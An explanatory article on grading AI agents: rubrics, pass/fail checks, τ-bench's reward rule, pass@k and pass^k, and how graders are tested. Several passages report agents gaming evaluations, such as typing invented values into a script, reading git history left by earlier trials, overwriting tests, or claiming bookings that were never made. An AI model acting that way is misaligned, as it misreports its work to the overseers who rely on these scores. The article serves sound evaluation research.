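# Grading AI agents on open-ended tasks: rubrics, human review, pass/fail checks, pass@k and pass^k

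## What is graded when an agent is tested

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It reads a request, calls tools (such as a web search, a spreadsheet program or an airline's booking system), reads the results, and continues until it hands over its work. In an agent evaluation, evaluators give the agent tasks, record what it does and score each attempt.

Grading an agent on a question with one short right answer is close to grading an ordinary exam. Longer tasks are harder to grade, because good work can take many forms and because the same agent, given the same task twice, may succeed once and fail once. Evaluators handle the variety with checks, rubrics and expert judgement, and the inconsistency by repeating the task and computing statistics such as pass@k and pass^k. These statistics depend on the other methods, because evaluators must score each attempt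 before they can compute a statistic over all of them.

Consistent evaluation practices are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that the US standards agency NIST ran until March 31, 2026. The field hasn't settled on a vocabulary either.

### The parts of an evaluation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service tasks, such as handling an airline customer's request to change a flight. A second language model plays the customer, the agent can look up and change reservations in a database, and a written policy sets out what the airline allows. In one example, the customer asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse the change and offer to cancel the booking and make a new one.

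Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives useful names to the parts of an agent test. A *task* is one test problem with defined inputs, such as a particular customer, ticket and policy, and a stated standard of success. A *trial* is one attempt at the task. The *transcript* is the full record of the trial, including the messages, the reasoning the model shows, and every tool call with its result. The *outcome* is the state of things when the trial ends, and a *grader* is whatever assigns the score.

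When an agent writes "your flight is booked", that sentence is part of the transcript. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The main reason to distinguish the two terms is that an agent can write the sentence without booking the flight.

In other jobs the outcome includes files. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a set of workflow tests, scores only the files the agent produced and the final state of the workspace or application. In other cases the requested work is itself a message. Every bookkeeping task in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) requires a written reply, so the final message is both part of the transcript and the delivered work. A message that only reports on something else, such as a booking, has to be checked against the thing it reports on.

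Testing an agent involves two pieces of software that are both called a "harness". The *agent harness*, or scaffold, turns a model into an agent by passing along its tool calls and returning the results. The *evaluation harness* runs the test. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces the second meaning to software engineering, where a test harness runs a program under controlled conditions and observes it from outside.

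The agent harness matters for reading any score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, define an agent as a pair, one model with one scaffold, and Anthropic treats the word the same way. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, measured how much the pairing can matter by running twelve models through five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of its attempts in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. Averaged over the eleven models that ran in all five, though, the harnesses were close together, between 42.9% and 45.2%, so the choice of model explains most of the spread. (Several of the authors maintain OpenClaw, the harness with the highest average. It beat Pi by a hundredth of a percentage point, so there isn't much to be suspicious about.)

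A model can have a low pass rate because the harness suits it badly. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post about work at the UK's AI Security Institute, says that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering effort would let the model solve more tasks.

*PLE* (2026), a benchmark of 85 engineering tasks, illustrates how an evaluation harness works. Each trial runs in a container, a sealed-off computing environment. The agent gets the instruction, the working files and six hours, but no rubric or feedback. When it exits, the software collects the deliverable files and grades them somewhere the agent can't access, so the agent can't see the reference answers either. Every model does every task three times in each harness.

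Repeated trials are only informative if each one starts from a clean environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of file changes) from earlier trials. Leftover files or exhausted memory can also make several trials fail for reasons unrelated to the agent.

Evaluation reports also use other names for the same parts. A transcript may be called a "trace" or "trajectory", and a trial may be called a "run" or "rollout". The most confusing case is probably Inspect, the open-source testing software for which UK AISI publishes a guide. In Inspect, a "task" is the whole test: a dataset of samples, a solver that answers them and a scorer that evaluates the answers.

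### Open in the route, open in the result

"Open-ended" covers two properties that have different consequences for grading.

The rebooking task can be completed in different ways. The customer may mention the new destination first or last, and the agent may look up flights before or after asking about payment. But Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final state of the database, so a program can grade the result by comparing the agent's final database with the expected one. They tested the instructions by running them repeatedly and rewrote any that allowed more than one outcome. For instance, if the instructions left out the customer's preferred payment method, the simulated customer might name a different one each time.

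Anthropic advises against also grading the steps an agent takes, for example by requiring certain tool calls in a certain order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't think of.

A research report has no single correct version to compare it with, and two good reports on the same market might hardly share a sentence. Experts may disagree about whether a report is comprehensive, and the standard differs between a quick market scan and due diligence for an acquisition. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate ordinary desktop software, notes that checking programs become hard to write and validate when correctness depends on content or presentation. For example, a program can easily confirm that a slide deck exists and has twelve slides, but it is harder to write one that checks whether the slides make a sound case.

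A program can grade results on an open-ended task if all the acceptable ones share a property that it can test. For example, many different patches can repair the same bug, but a program can grade them all by running the repaired software and checking how it behaves. It might check that the login page now rejects an empty password. Programs mostly can't test whether code is easy to maintain, so evaluators tend to add a rubric for that.

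One task can be open in both ways. In one ShellBench task, the agent must pick a restaurant for a dinner party from a folder of conflicting records and write a short note that explains the choice and names the files it is based on. Only one venue is right, but the note can be written in many ways. Koc and colleagues report that agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts but passed in only 152. Most of the other attempts failed only because the note didn't name the required sources. How well agents do on this task therefore depends a great deal on which part of the outcome is graded.

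A task's author decides that it has a single correct end state, but an agent may find another defensible solution. On a flight-booking problem from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it for the customer's benefit. The evaluation counted this as a failure. Anthropic, which developed the model, considers the solution better for the user than the expected one. An airline might disagree, and comparing databases can't settle which solution is better.

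### Programs, models and people as graders

A program can check the outcome by querying the database, running the tests or comparing a number with the expected value. This is fast and cheap, and it normally gives the same result for the same outcome, but it can reject a correct outcome that the program's author didn't anticipate.

A model used as a grader, called a model judge, assesses the work against a rubric, a written list of criteria for that task. It can grade free-form work, but its verdicts can change from one reading to the next and need checking against human ones. The material a judge sees varies a lot. The judge in APEX-Accounting receives the task, one criterion and the agent's final output, while ShellBench's judge is itself an agent that opens the files the tested agent created or changed.

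People, usually specialists in the field, grade finished work directly or choose the better of two pieces. GDPval, a test of professional work in 44 occupations, has experts compare a model's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which is which. Human review is slow and expensive. Evaluators also use it to check whether a model judge is reliable.

Evaluations often mix grading methods. In ShellBench, a model judge grades 90 tasks and programs grade the other 10. Koc and colleagues used a judge for most tasks because automated text matching is often too brittle for answers that can be worded in many ways.

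### Why the same agent gives different results

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents* (2026) ran its agents at temperature 1.0, where variation is expected, because most providers use that default and the aim was to measure the consistency users would see.

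A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which one model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

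The texts differ because a server handles many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. When Thinking Machines substituted routines whose arithmetic doesn't depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts came out the same, though generation was slower. An evaluator who rents a model through a company's servers can't make that substitution.

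In a chat, a small difference in a model's output may only change a phrase, but an agent acts on its own earlier words, so the difference can grow. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two trials of one agent at temperature 0, on a task in Django, a widely used web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then it mentioned searching for a particular class in one trial and checking the source code in the other. The first remark led to a search of a single file, and the second to a search of a whole directory. In one trial, the agent put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program, while in the other it found the right place and solved the task.

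One study ran agents ten times each on 500 coding tasks, using three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. The same agent's pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, which is more than many announced improvements.

The agent's environment can also vary. τ-bench's simulated customer words the same request differently in each trial by design, because real customers do. Live websites can change between trials too. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents* removes this variation by using tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between trials has to come from the model.

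### One trial, then many

An evaluator therefore has to judge how good each trial was and then work out, from the verdicts on many trials, how often the agent does well.

Suppose the rebooking agent makes four attempts at the same task, and after three of them the database holds the right reservation. Its pass rate is 75%. Two other measures are *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k trials passes, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k trials pass. With k = 4, these attempts count as a success under pass@k but not under pass^k. Both measures are averaged over tasks. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work like customer service, where each customer needs the agent to get it right. Pass@k suits code generation better, since a programmer can generate several versions and keep one that passes the tests.

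The estimate of pass^k for a task is calculated from the number of trials, the number that passed, and k. The formula includes nothing about the task itself or what makes a trial good, so a grader has to decide beforehand whether each trial passed.

For APEX-Accounting, accounting experts wrote a rubric for each of 160 tasks, with 13.7 criteria on average. Nine models attempted every task eight times, and a model judge decided whether each attempt met each criterion. Benchek and colleagues then counted the fully correct attempts and reported a best pass@8 of 21.5% and a best pass^8 of 2.6%. A rubric with fewer or more lenient criteria would have given higher figures for the same work. *APEX-Agents* (2026) also grades each trial before computing the statistics. It runs eight trials on each of 480 tasks and passes a trial only if the output meets every criterion.

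Some rubrics produce a graded score, so someone has to choose the score at which a trial counts as passed. This choice can change the pass rate substantially. *EverydayBench* (2026) uses a threshold of 85%, which 31.72% of all runs meet. For the same runs, the pass rate would be 53.86% with a threshold of 75% and 7.38% with a threshold of 95%.

Running more trials doesn't correct a grader's mistakes, either. If a grader reads the agent's last message but never checks the database, an agent that always announces a booking without making one would score a pass^8 of 100% over eight trials of every task.

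## Pass/fail checks on the final result

A pass/fail check is a program that runs after the agent has finished, tests the outcome and gives the trial a 1 or a 0. The simplest kind compares the agent's number or text with the right answer. Most agent tasks need more than that, because the agent has to change something, for example repair a program or update a booking.

The usual grader for code is a test suite. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 coding tasks, the agent edits the code of a popular Python project to fix a reported problem. The grader then runs tests that failed before the fix and must now pass, along with tests that passed before and must still pass, so an agent can't succeed by repairing one feature and breaking another. The grader doesn't compare the new code with the project developers' own fix.

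For other work, the program inspects the final state of the environment, which it can do without a record of the agent's steps. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, checks the address and content of the page the agent ended on. If the task was to place an order, it also checks the website's records, since a confirmation page alone wouldn't prove that the order exists. OSWorld gives agents a whole desktop computer. According to Anthropic, its scripts check files, application settings, database contents and elements of the screen.

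### When the route matters

An evaluator could instead write down the tool calls that a correct agent should make and compare the agent's calls with the list. But most tasks have many correct lists. In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants to change the flight, change the passenger and check three bags. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study of where agents go wrong, gives three orders in which an agent can make these changes without breaking the airline's policy. A grader that accepted only one of them would fail an agent that used either of the others, and perhaps also one that looked up the reservation twice.

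Lookups make up most of what an agent does. Only 14–18% of the steps in these trials changed anything in the database, so a check on the full sequence would mostly test steps that hardly affect the result. Cuadron and colleagues estimated how little. With Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each state-changing action too many or too few, compared with a successful reference run, cut the odds of success by 96%. Each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%, and for GPT-5 the effect of lookups was too small to distinguish from zero. (Part of this follows from the scoring. Success on these tasks largely means reaching a particular database state, which a lookup can't alter.)

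Some steps should have their own check because skipping them is a mistake that the final result doesn't show. If a support agent refunds a purchase without verifying the customer's identity, the records look the same as they would after a proper refund. In Anthropic's sample evaluation for such a task, a state check confirms that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and a second check requires the transcript to contain a call to an identity verification tool, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation to the customer. The sample also limits the trial to ten turns and has a model judge grade the agent's empathy, the clarity of its explanation and whether its answer rests on the policy it looked up. An evaluator would presumably also want to check that the verification came before the refund.

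A program can easily check for a required step when that step is a tool call. If the agent verifies customers by asking for their date of birth, a person or a language model has to read the conversation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested τ-bench agents against four rules, including identity verification and a ban on unauthorised changes, and had a language model look for violations in the full transcripts.

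In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes pass/fail programs for agent tasks. The programs compare the environment before and after the trial wherever that can settle a requirement, and use the transcript only for what the state can't show. This is a sensible way to divide the work. In the refund task, the database shows whether the money went out and to which card, but only the transcript shows whether the customer agreed to it first.

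### How τ-bench computes its reward

τ-bench gives each trial a reward that is the product of two factors:

r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is 0 or 1. The first, r_action, is 1 if the database at the end of the trial is identical to the expected one. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain all the information the task's author marked as required. Because the rule multiplies them, a trial passes only if both are 1.

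Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp and asks how much the refund will be. r_action depends on whether the database now records the return of that lamp, with the refund going to the right payment method. r_output depends on whether the correct amount, such as 38.50, appears somewhere in what the agent wrote. An agent that processes the return but never mentions the amount scores 1 × 0 = 0. If the customer hadn't asked about the amount, the task would have no required information, and r_output would be 1 whatever the agent wrote.

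The task's author specifies the expected database by listing the changes a correct agent would make. The grader compares only the resulting database with the agent's final one, not the steps used to reach them.

This comparison requires each task to have only one correct end state. To ensure that, Yao and colleagues wrote and verified the customer scenarios by hand, which is slow. Each later trial can then be graded objectively with one database comparison, while the conversation can still vary as real conversations do. The initial work seems worthwhile for a benchmark meant to run each task many times, as pass^k requires.

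As a result, τ-bench can't include tasks with several good outcomes. If a customer asks for "a reasonable flight on Friday", the task writer has to add preferences until only one flight fits. τ-bench also can't include a customer who wants some gesture to make up for a delay if the policy leaves the gesture to the agent's discretion. Its scores therefore cover only the part of customer service where the rules and the request together determine a single correct outcome.

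An evaluator can relax the requirement a little by listing several acceptable end states. Cuadron and colleagues did this when they corrected τ-bench. In one task, the original answer key accepted only a booking with no checked bags. They read the policy as equally allowing a booking with three free bags, so they rewrote the key to accept both. In another task, they accepted totals of 0, 3, 6 or 9 bags. This works when there are few variants and the author can think of them all.

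In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend as a general rule that the expected states include every state a successful run could produce. They also recommend comparing things the agent had no reason to touch. If a task is to edit one file, a grader that checks only that file will miss any others that the agent deleted. τ-bench follows the second recommendation by comparing the whole database.

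Yao and colleagues say that a reward of 1 under their rule is necessary but not sufficient for a successful trial. The policy tells the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before it issues a return. An agent that issues the return without asking leaves the same database as one that asked, and gets the same reward. The pass rate is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often the agent handled the customer correctly. Even this holds only if the answer keys are right, and many of τ-bench's were wrong.

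### Good work that fails

A false fail is a good trial that the grader marks as bad. The most dramatic published case is probably CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the papers' code. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher examined the failures and found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". Some task descriptions were also ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness, so nobody could have reproduced their results exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. The published figures don't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the grading fixes, so we can't attribute the whole 53-point gain to grading errors.

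In other cases the grader tests something the task description never mentions. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks that agents do through a command line, found that a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found tasks whose instructions set a lower target score than the grader required. Models that followed the instruction therefore failed, while those that ignored it did better.

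It is debatable whether Opus 4.5 deserved to fail the τ²-bench booking with the loophole, but some of τ-bench's answer keys were wrong. In one retail task, the key required the agent to exchange an item for the same item, which the shop's policy forbids. In an airline task, the key included a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows one only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wanted to do neither. Wrong keys can therefore cause false passes as well as false failures, since an agent had to break the policy to pass the airline task.

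Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors capped the achievable score at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail ones. They also found instructions that left out something the agent needed to know in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and the key accepts only one of them. They corrected the keys, filled in the instructions and ran three models on both versions, averaging over three runs:

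| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

On the original airline tasks the models are within six points of each other, which is the equivalent of three tasks, and GPT-5 comes last. On the corrected ones it comes first, 20 points ahead of Qwen. A buyer who chose between them on the original scores could easily have picked the wrong one. (Some of the improvement may come from the fuller instructions, which make the tasks clearer as well as the grading fairer.)

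Some of the corrections would not have changed a pass/fail result. In one task, the old answer key included flight searches unrelated to the request. Removing them doesn't affect a grader that compares databases, because searches don't change the database.

Rabanser and colleagues report that 24 of the 50 airline tasks are flawed, a finding they credit to Cuadron and colleagues. Besides wrong answer keys and vague instructions, the flaws include requests about dates that had already passed, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on those 26 tasks with results on the full set. Accuracy rose for every agent when the flawed tasks were removed. Agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, since an agent looks overconfident when it solves a task, says so and is marked wrong.

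But agents' results on repeated attempts at the same task didn't reliably become more consistent. This isn't surprising, because a wrong answer key can make a good agent fail every attempt, which looks perfectly consistent.

The tasks in τ-bench have kept changing. Future AGI, a software vendor, reports that the 2026 version, τ³-bench, includes more than 75 task fixes, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

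Test suites have the same weakness. According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-bench Verified, and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject a valid solution. For instance, a test might require the exact wording of an error message that the bug report doesn't specify. How often such tests do reject valid solutions depends on what agents submit. The reviewers discarded 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified come from the rest.

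A sound grader can also go out of date. In OSWorld's Chrome section, grading scripts find elements of live web pages by their labels in the page's code. By 2025, website redesigns had broken 13 of the 46 tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered the leading open-source agent's measured score by 28 percentage points.

Language models also seem to write checks that are too strict. Zhang and colleagues had several agent harnesses write graders for existing benchmarks and found that the graders that ran at all went wrong mainly by rejecting correct solutions. They instruct their own system to make each check as loose as it can be while still separating correct solutions from incorrect ones, which is decent advice for human authors too. For example, a check can test for the type of an error and ignore the exact message.

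### Bad work that passes

Loosening a check risks false passes, where the grader marks a bad trial as good. Zhu and colleagues ran τ-bench with an agent that returns empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks. That was more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench came out in 2024.

The reward rule explains this. Some of τ-bench's customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the agent should refuse. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one. An agent that never answers leaves the database unchanged, so r_action is 1. These tasks require no particular information in the reply, so r_output is also 1. In the retail tasks, where fewer requests are impossible, an agent that does nothing passes only 6% of tasks.

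τ-bench's refusal tasks would be better if they required some positive evidence of a refusal, such as a message that tells the customer why the change isn't possible. That is harder to grade by matching text, because an agent can phrase a refusal in many ways. Dropping the refusal tasks would be a poor remedy, because a test with only permissible requests wouldn't penalize an agent that always complied. Anthropic had a related problem when it tested web search in its Claude app. It needed both questions that call for a search and questions that don't, so that the model wouldn't learn to search for everything.

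At a minimum, evaluators can run the idle agent and report its score beside the others. An airline score of 45% is less impressive when an agent that does nothing scores 38%. Current agents do much better, and the best one in Princeton University's results passes 83.1% of the 26 clean tasks. Subtracting 38 points from every score would be wrong, though, because a good agent also passes the refusal tasks, by correctly refusing.

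The second half of the reward also has a gap. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required information is text copied from the database. The grader only checks that this text appears somewhere in the agent's messages, so an agent that recited the entire database to the customer would pass this check.

Other false passes occur when the check tests for a sign of success that can also appear when the agent fails. CVE-Bench measures whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes the application's database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

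Tests can also cover too few cases. KernelBench tests whether agents can write kernels, small programs that do calculations on a graphics chip, by comparing each kernel's output with that of a correct version on random inputs. The inputs had different values but always the same shape and memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated scores by about 31 percentage points. Varying the shapes and layouts as well would fix the problem, and is easy to do once the problem is known.

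Expert review reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. A year after the screening that produced SWE-bench Verified, a check found that 26 of its 500 tasks (5.2%) still had tests that accepted wrong patches. Zhu and colleagues report that this made 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard incorrect, because the leading agents' scores were so close. Even a patch that fixes the bug can be one that the project's maintainers would reject.

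Checking only the final result also doesn't show how an agent obtained it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists shortcuts that agents took on CORE-Bench instead of reproducing a paper's results. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't get a script to run and typed invented values into it. Invented values will usually be wrong, but an agent that copied the right values from the text of the paper it was supposed to reproduce would pass a check that only compares numbers. Agents can also tamper with the grader, for example by overwriting the tests.

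### Testing the grader

Evaluators can catch many of these errors before they test any agent. They first write a reference solution that is known to be correct and run the grader on it. If it passes, the task is solvable and the grader accepts at least one good answer. Anthropic recommends doing this for every task. It also suggests checking that the task description is clear enough for two experts in the field to independently reach the same verdict on an attempt.

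The second step is to give the grader bad work. Zhang and colleagues did this for several benchmarks, including τ²-bench, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, because they wanted to use the official verdicts as a standard and needed to know which to trust. For each coding task, they ran the official tests on the correct patch, an empty patch, and the correct patch with one of its added lines removed. For τ²-bench, they used an agent's run, the same run without its last change to the database, and a run in which nothing happened. For Terminal-Bench, they cut the reference script short or corrupted one of the files it produced.

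They then applied up to five conditions, depending on the benchmark:

- The grader accepts the reference solution.
- It accepts some attempts and rejects others.
- If one check is deleted from the grader, the verdict on some attempt changes. Otherwise the set of attempts never puts that check to the test.
- A person looks into every verdict that differs from the intended one.
- Three runs of the grader on the same work agree.

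This procedure exposed defects in the official graders of six benchmarks. An idle run would have caught τ-bench's refusal tasks straight away.

This method is worse at catching false fails, because the reference is often the only good attempt and the bad ones are mostly damaged copies of it. It would have missed the problem with CORE-Bench's strict number check, since the reference answer "96.124991…" matches itself. To find out whether a grader rejects good answers that differ from the reference, an evaluator needs some of those answers. The easiest way to find them is to read agent trials that the grader failed.

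Pass rates help reviewers decide which tasks to inspect first. If a strong model fails all 100 attempts at a task, Anthropic considers a broken task a more likely explanation than an incapable agent. On a benchmark of very hard problems, many sound tasks will also have a 0% pass rate, so a reference solution is better evidence of whether a task works. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing pass rates with task difficulty, since failure on easy tasks suggests an impossible task or a faulty grader, and success only on hard tasks suggests a shortcut.

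An unexpectedly high pass rate deserves the same suspicion. While revising CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed one kind of attack, which requires making a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader counted any visit to that server as a success, and the agents could reach it directly from their own machine without attacking the application. Success rates fell by 10% after that route was closed.

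## How a rubric turns open-ended work into a score

Suppose an agent has to compare suppliers, using a folder of company files, and email a short report to an outside consultant. Two experienced buyers might disagree about whether the report is good, and a bare verdict from either wouldn't tell the agent's developer what went wrong. The same buyers would probably agree on narrower questions, such as whether the recommended supplier fits the budget. A rubric replaces the broad question with a list of narrow ones and a rule for combining the answers. For this task it might look like this:

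| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The recommended supplier fits the stated budget | 0.30 |
| The total costs match the quotes in the folder | 0.25 |
| The report gives a reason for rejecting each other supplier | 0.20 |
| The report points out that one of the quotes has expired | 0.15 |
| The report lists the files it draws on | 0.10 |

### What makes a criterion usable

Koc and colleagues write each ShellBench criterion as a short true-or-false statement with a condition for passing, and label it as either correctness or safety. Their 90 judge-graded tasks have 721 criteria in total, with 5 to 13 per task.

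A criterion should test a single point. If it reads "the report is accurate and well sourced", a grader has no right answer for a report that is accurate but cites nothing. A draft rubric in *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint tasks, had a milder form of this problem. The task was to remove a red annotation from a chart, and the rubric treated the removal as one step, although the annotation consists of a text label and an arrow. Reviewers split the criterion in two, so an agent that deletes only the label now gets some credit.

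Two criteria shouldn't test the same point, because the agent then loses points twice for one mistake. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 406 office tasks set in simulated organisations, asked reviewers to look for redundant criteria and recommend merging or removing them.

The grader also needs evidence it can observe. It can look up whether "the report states each supplier's total cost" more easily than whether "the agent considered the budget", which is a claim about the agent's reasoning. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on personal errands, such as paying back a friend, on a simulated desktop computer. The researchers accepted a task only after confirming that a grader could check each criterion from a screenshot. Sometimes the task has to ask for the evidence. One OfficeTown task, to design fixtures that hold a metal part in place,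 requires the agent to deliver editable geometry or the code that generates it, because a grader can't rebuild a design from a picture.

Finally, the agent must be able to tell what the rubric demands. In ShellBench's dinner task, the criterion about naming sources is fair in this respect because the user asks for "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call".

A criterion can test for something the request doesn't mention. A careful buyer would notice an expired quote without prompting, so it is fair to expect the same of the agent if the expiry date appears somewhere in the folder. A criterion that enforced a company rule missing from the files would be unfair. Jang and colleagues guarded against this by running every task themselves and confirming that the agent could get the expected answer from the simulated computer alone.

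### Leaving room for other good answers

Rubric writers usually have a solution in mind and can easily write criteria that describe it. "Recommends Hartley Ltd" is a fine criterion if Hartley is the only supplier that qualifies. If three suppliers qualify, the criterion should state what they have in common, such as a price within the budget.

OfficeTown's fixture task requires this approach because the agent must produce two substantially different designs, and nobody could list all the acceptable ones in advance. The brief sets a maximum footprint and height and requires access for inspection. Using the rubric, a grader checks whether the agent's claims about access agree with the geometry of its designs and whether someone else could reproduce its calculations. The grader can check both even for a design the author did not anticipate.

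In Gandhi and colleagues' project, language models drafted the rubrics, and some of the drafts were too rigid. For a task to turn a slide's background light blue, the draft code tested the colour numerically and was very fragile. For a task involving bullet points, it checked for only one of PowerPoint's several technical forms of bullet. The reviewers replaced both tests with a model that checks an image of the slide. This accepts more correct solutions, but the score now depends on how well the model judges the image.

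ShellBench doesn't give its judge the reference answer, so the judge can't mark an attempt down just for differing from it. The criteria therefore have to include all the information the judge needs. If the dinner rubric said only "chooses a suitable venue", the judge would have to work out which restaurants were open that evening.

### Four ways to combine the verdicts

The most common rule is a weighted sum:

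S = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Some rubrics also allow values of sᵢ between 0 and 1. Jang and colleagues score each of their 184 tasks this way and then average over tasks. A supplier report that meets every criterion except listing its files scores 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.90.

A pass threshold turns this score into a verdict. The attempt passes if S ≥ t, for some chosen t such as 0.85.

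All-or-nothing grading ignores the weights and passes an attempt only if it meets every criterion, so the result is the product of all the sᵢ. τ-bench combines its two checks the same way.

The remaining rule separates a few blockers from the other criteria, which form a weighted quality score Q with their weights rescaled to add up to 1. An attempt passes if it satisfies every blocker and Q ≥ t, so a high Q can't make up for a failed blocker.

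Changing the last criterion in the supplier rubric shows why blockers matter. The original criterion is "the report lists the files it draws on", and the new one is "the agent doesn't send the confidential price file outside the company". Both have a weight of 0.10. One agent, graded with the original rubric, doesn't list its files. Another, graded with the new rubric, attaches the confidential file to its email. Both do everything else correctly.

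| Rule | Files not listed | Confidential file sent outside |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Threshold of 0.85 | pass | pass |
| All-or-nothing | fail | fail |
| Confidentiality as a blocker, threshold of 0.85 | pass, quality 0.90 | fail, quality 1.00 |

The company would accept the report without a file list but would be furious about the leak. Only the blocker gives verdicts that match those reactions, because raising the threshold to 0.95 would fail both attempts and lowering it would pass both.

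Giving confidentiality a larger weight would help, but only partly. With a threshold of t, any criterion that weighs more than 1 − t acts as a blocker, because an attempt that misses it can't reach t. At t = 0.85, a weight of 0.20 would be enough to fail the leaking agent. But the weights have to add up to 1, so at most six criteria can be blockers, and six would leave little weight for anything else. The leaking agent would also still score 0.80, and that score would count in an average over tasks.

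Giving a prohibition a large weight also rewards an agent for doing nothing, as τ-bench's refusal tasks do. If confidentiality had a weight of 0.50, an agent that never wrote a report would score 0.50, the same as one that wrote a complete report but leaked the file. A blocker avoids this because satisfying it earns no points.

An evaluator still has to decide which criteria deserve to be blockers, and a label such as "safety" doesn't settle it. On one ShellBench task about freight charges, 40.3% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, which is a good candidate for a blocker. The safety criterion that agents failed most often, among the tasks chosen for public release, requires a plan for collecting a child from school. Agents failed it in 79.5% of attempts, and an answer that doesn't mention the pickup at all fails too. Koc and colleagues found that silence fails six of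 the ten most-failed safety criteria in this group, so these criteria partly measure whether the answer is complete. (The child's parents might want a blocker anyway.)

OfficeTown's experts rated each criterion by importance: critical if failing it makes the work essentially unusable, major if failing it substantially harms the result, minor if failing it leaves the core intact, and optional if it is a refinement. Wei and colleagues turn these ratings into weights of 25, 13, 7 and 3, and split each weight equally among the criteria in that group. A task's score is the total weight of the criteria the attempt meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria that apply.

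Suppose a task has one group of criteria at each level, with four criteria in the critical group. Each critical criterion then weighs 25 ÷ 4 = 6.25, less than a single major criterion with a weight of 13. An attempt that missed one critical criterion and met everything else would score (48 − 6.25) ÷ 48 = 87%, although by definition the work is close to unusable. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that an attempt met every critical criterion. OfficeTown also reports a pass rate, which counts only attempts that meet every required criterion that applies.

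### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. Its example is a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. This agent is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately, and Anthropic thinks the results should show the difference.

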